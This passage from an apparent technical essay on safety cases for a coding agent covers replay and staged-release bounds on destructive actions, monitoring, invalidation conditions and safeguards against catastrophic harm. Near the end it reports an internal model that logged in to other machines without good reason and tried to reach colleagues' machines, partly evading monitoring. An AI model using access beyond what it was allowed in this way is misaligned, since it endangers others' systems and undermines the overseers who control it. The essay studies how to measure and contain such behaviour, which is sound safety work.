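Real sessions avoid several of these problems. Suppose the developer releases the agent to a small group of customers, monitors 30,000 sessions and detects no destructive action. The zero-failure bound is 10 in 100,000, or 12.5 after allowing for failures the grader misses. This is tighter than the bound of 18.75 from ten times as many replays, because real sessions don't require the fidelity factor or the density ratio.

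Each real session counts as much as 15 replays. If the replay argument also holds for these customers, the 300,000 replays count as another 20,000 real sessions, and the combined bound is 7.5 in 100,000.

The bound of 12.5 applies only to the users and tasks in that stage. If some types of session are up to 3 times as common among other customers, the bound for those customers is 37.5, which is weaker than the replay bound. The stage can also cause the harm it is meant to measure, since 30,000 sessions would include five or six destructive actions on average at the highest failure rate consistent with the replays. A developer should use staged release only where a first failure is tolerable, for example because every customer in the group has backups that the agent can't reach.

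Monitoring makes failures harder to count, because nobody sees what a stopped command would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The coding agent's developer can run the stopped command in a copy of the system and count a failure if the command destroys anything it shouldn't.

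Salako and Muhammad also show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that omit the type of each failure, even when they try to be cautious. The developer should therefore log what the agent tried to destroy, as well as whether the session failed.

Evidence from early releases can support later, larger ones. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this could work for a new type of aircraft, which might make 100 million flights or more but only about 1,000 before certification. Those test flights can't support confidence in the type's whole lifetime, but together with other evidence they can support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. A safe record over those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

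*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how quickly a release can grow in this way. It starts with the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else. The table applies its results to the coding agent after 30,000 clean sessions.

| Confidence before release that the agent never fails | Further sessions with 95% confidence of no failure |
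|---|---|
| 92% | 150,000 |
| 82% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 |
| 7% | 1,200 |

Even 50% confidence that a language model will never run a destructive command seems generous. That confidence supports 6,000 sessions, which would take less than a day at 50,000 sessions a week, so the developer would have to keep the group small for a long time. The method also assumes that the system and its use don't change. A single failure removes all the confidence the method gives, because it proves that the system has a fault. The simple bound on the failure rate changes less, rising from 12.5 to about 20 in 100,000 after one detected failure in the 30,000 sessions.

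When conditions change, the developer can sometimes still count part of the old record as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. The benefit of more winter driving levels off, partly because winter driving can't show whether summer is more dangerous. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, so the coding agent's developer could use it for new customers but not for a new model.

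### Conditions that void the argument

A transfer argument should state in advance what would make it invalid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers justify how long a case will remain valid and explain what behaviour would invalidate it. The coding agent's developer could set these conditions:

- **New tools or a new model:** If the agent gains access to customers' cloud accounts, the old replays contain no chance for it to damage one. The developer needs new replays and a new fidelity factor.
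- **New users:** The argument ends if any type of session exceeds three times its share of the replays, or if a type appears that the replays didn't include.
- **Drift:** Customers' requests and systems change over time. Destructive actions are too rare to show a trend, so the developer should track something more common, such as how often the alarm halts a command. If that rate doubles, the argument is suspended until someone explains why.
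- **A missed forecast:** The argument ends if the real rate of a closely related behaviour, such as exceeding permissions, is more than 5 times its forecast. Across 20 less closely related behaviours, the developer should expect about one miss that large. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if misses were independent, so they would also void the argument.

If one of these conditions occurs, the developer can return to an earlier stage of release while it investigates. After pausing access to an internal model, OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying some of the situations in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other running machines without good reason and tried to reach some that belonged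 to other employees. Replaying known failures can show that a repair works on them, but the developer needs fresh sessions to support a new bound on the overall rate.

### Harms too severe to learn from

Some harms must not happen even once, such as destroying a hospital's records along with all their backups. A staged release could itself cause such a harm, and past forecast errors don't cover it. Replays may not reveal it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million would have about a 90% chance of missing it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model alone can't give enough assurance for such high-stakes deployments.

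For these harms, the developer should limit what the agent can do, however it behaves. For example, the hospital could keep its backups under credentials that the agent never receives and delay every permanent deletion by 30 days. The safety case then depends mainly on the safeguards. Testers can attack these directly by using the agent's permissions in a copy of the system to try to destroy the records permanently. The developer still has to show that the real system has the same access rules, but engineers can check those rules, and the rules don't change during testing. If no safeguard can prevent the harm, the developer should keep the agent out of any system where it could occur.
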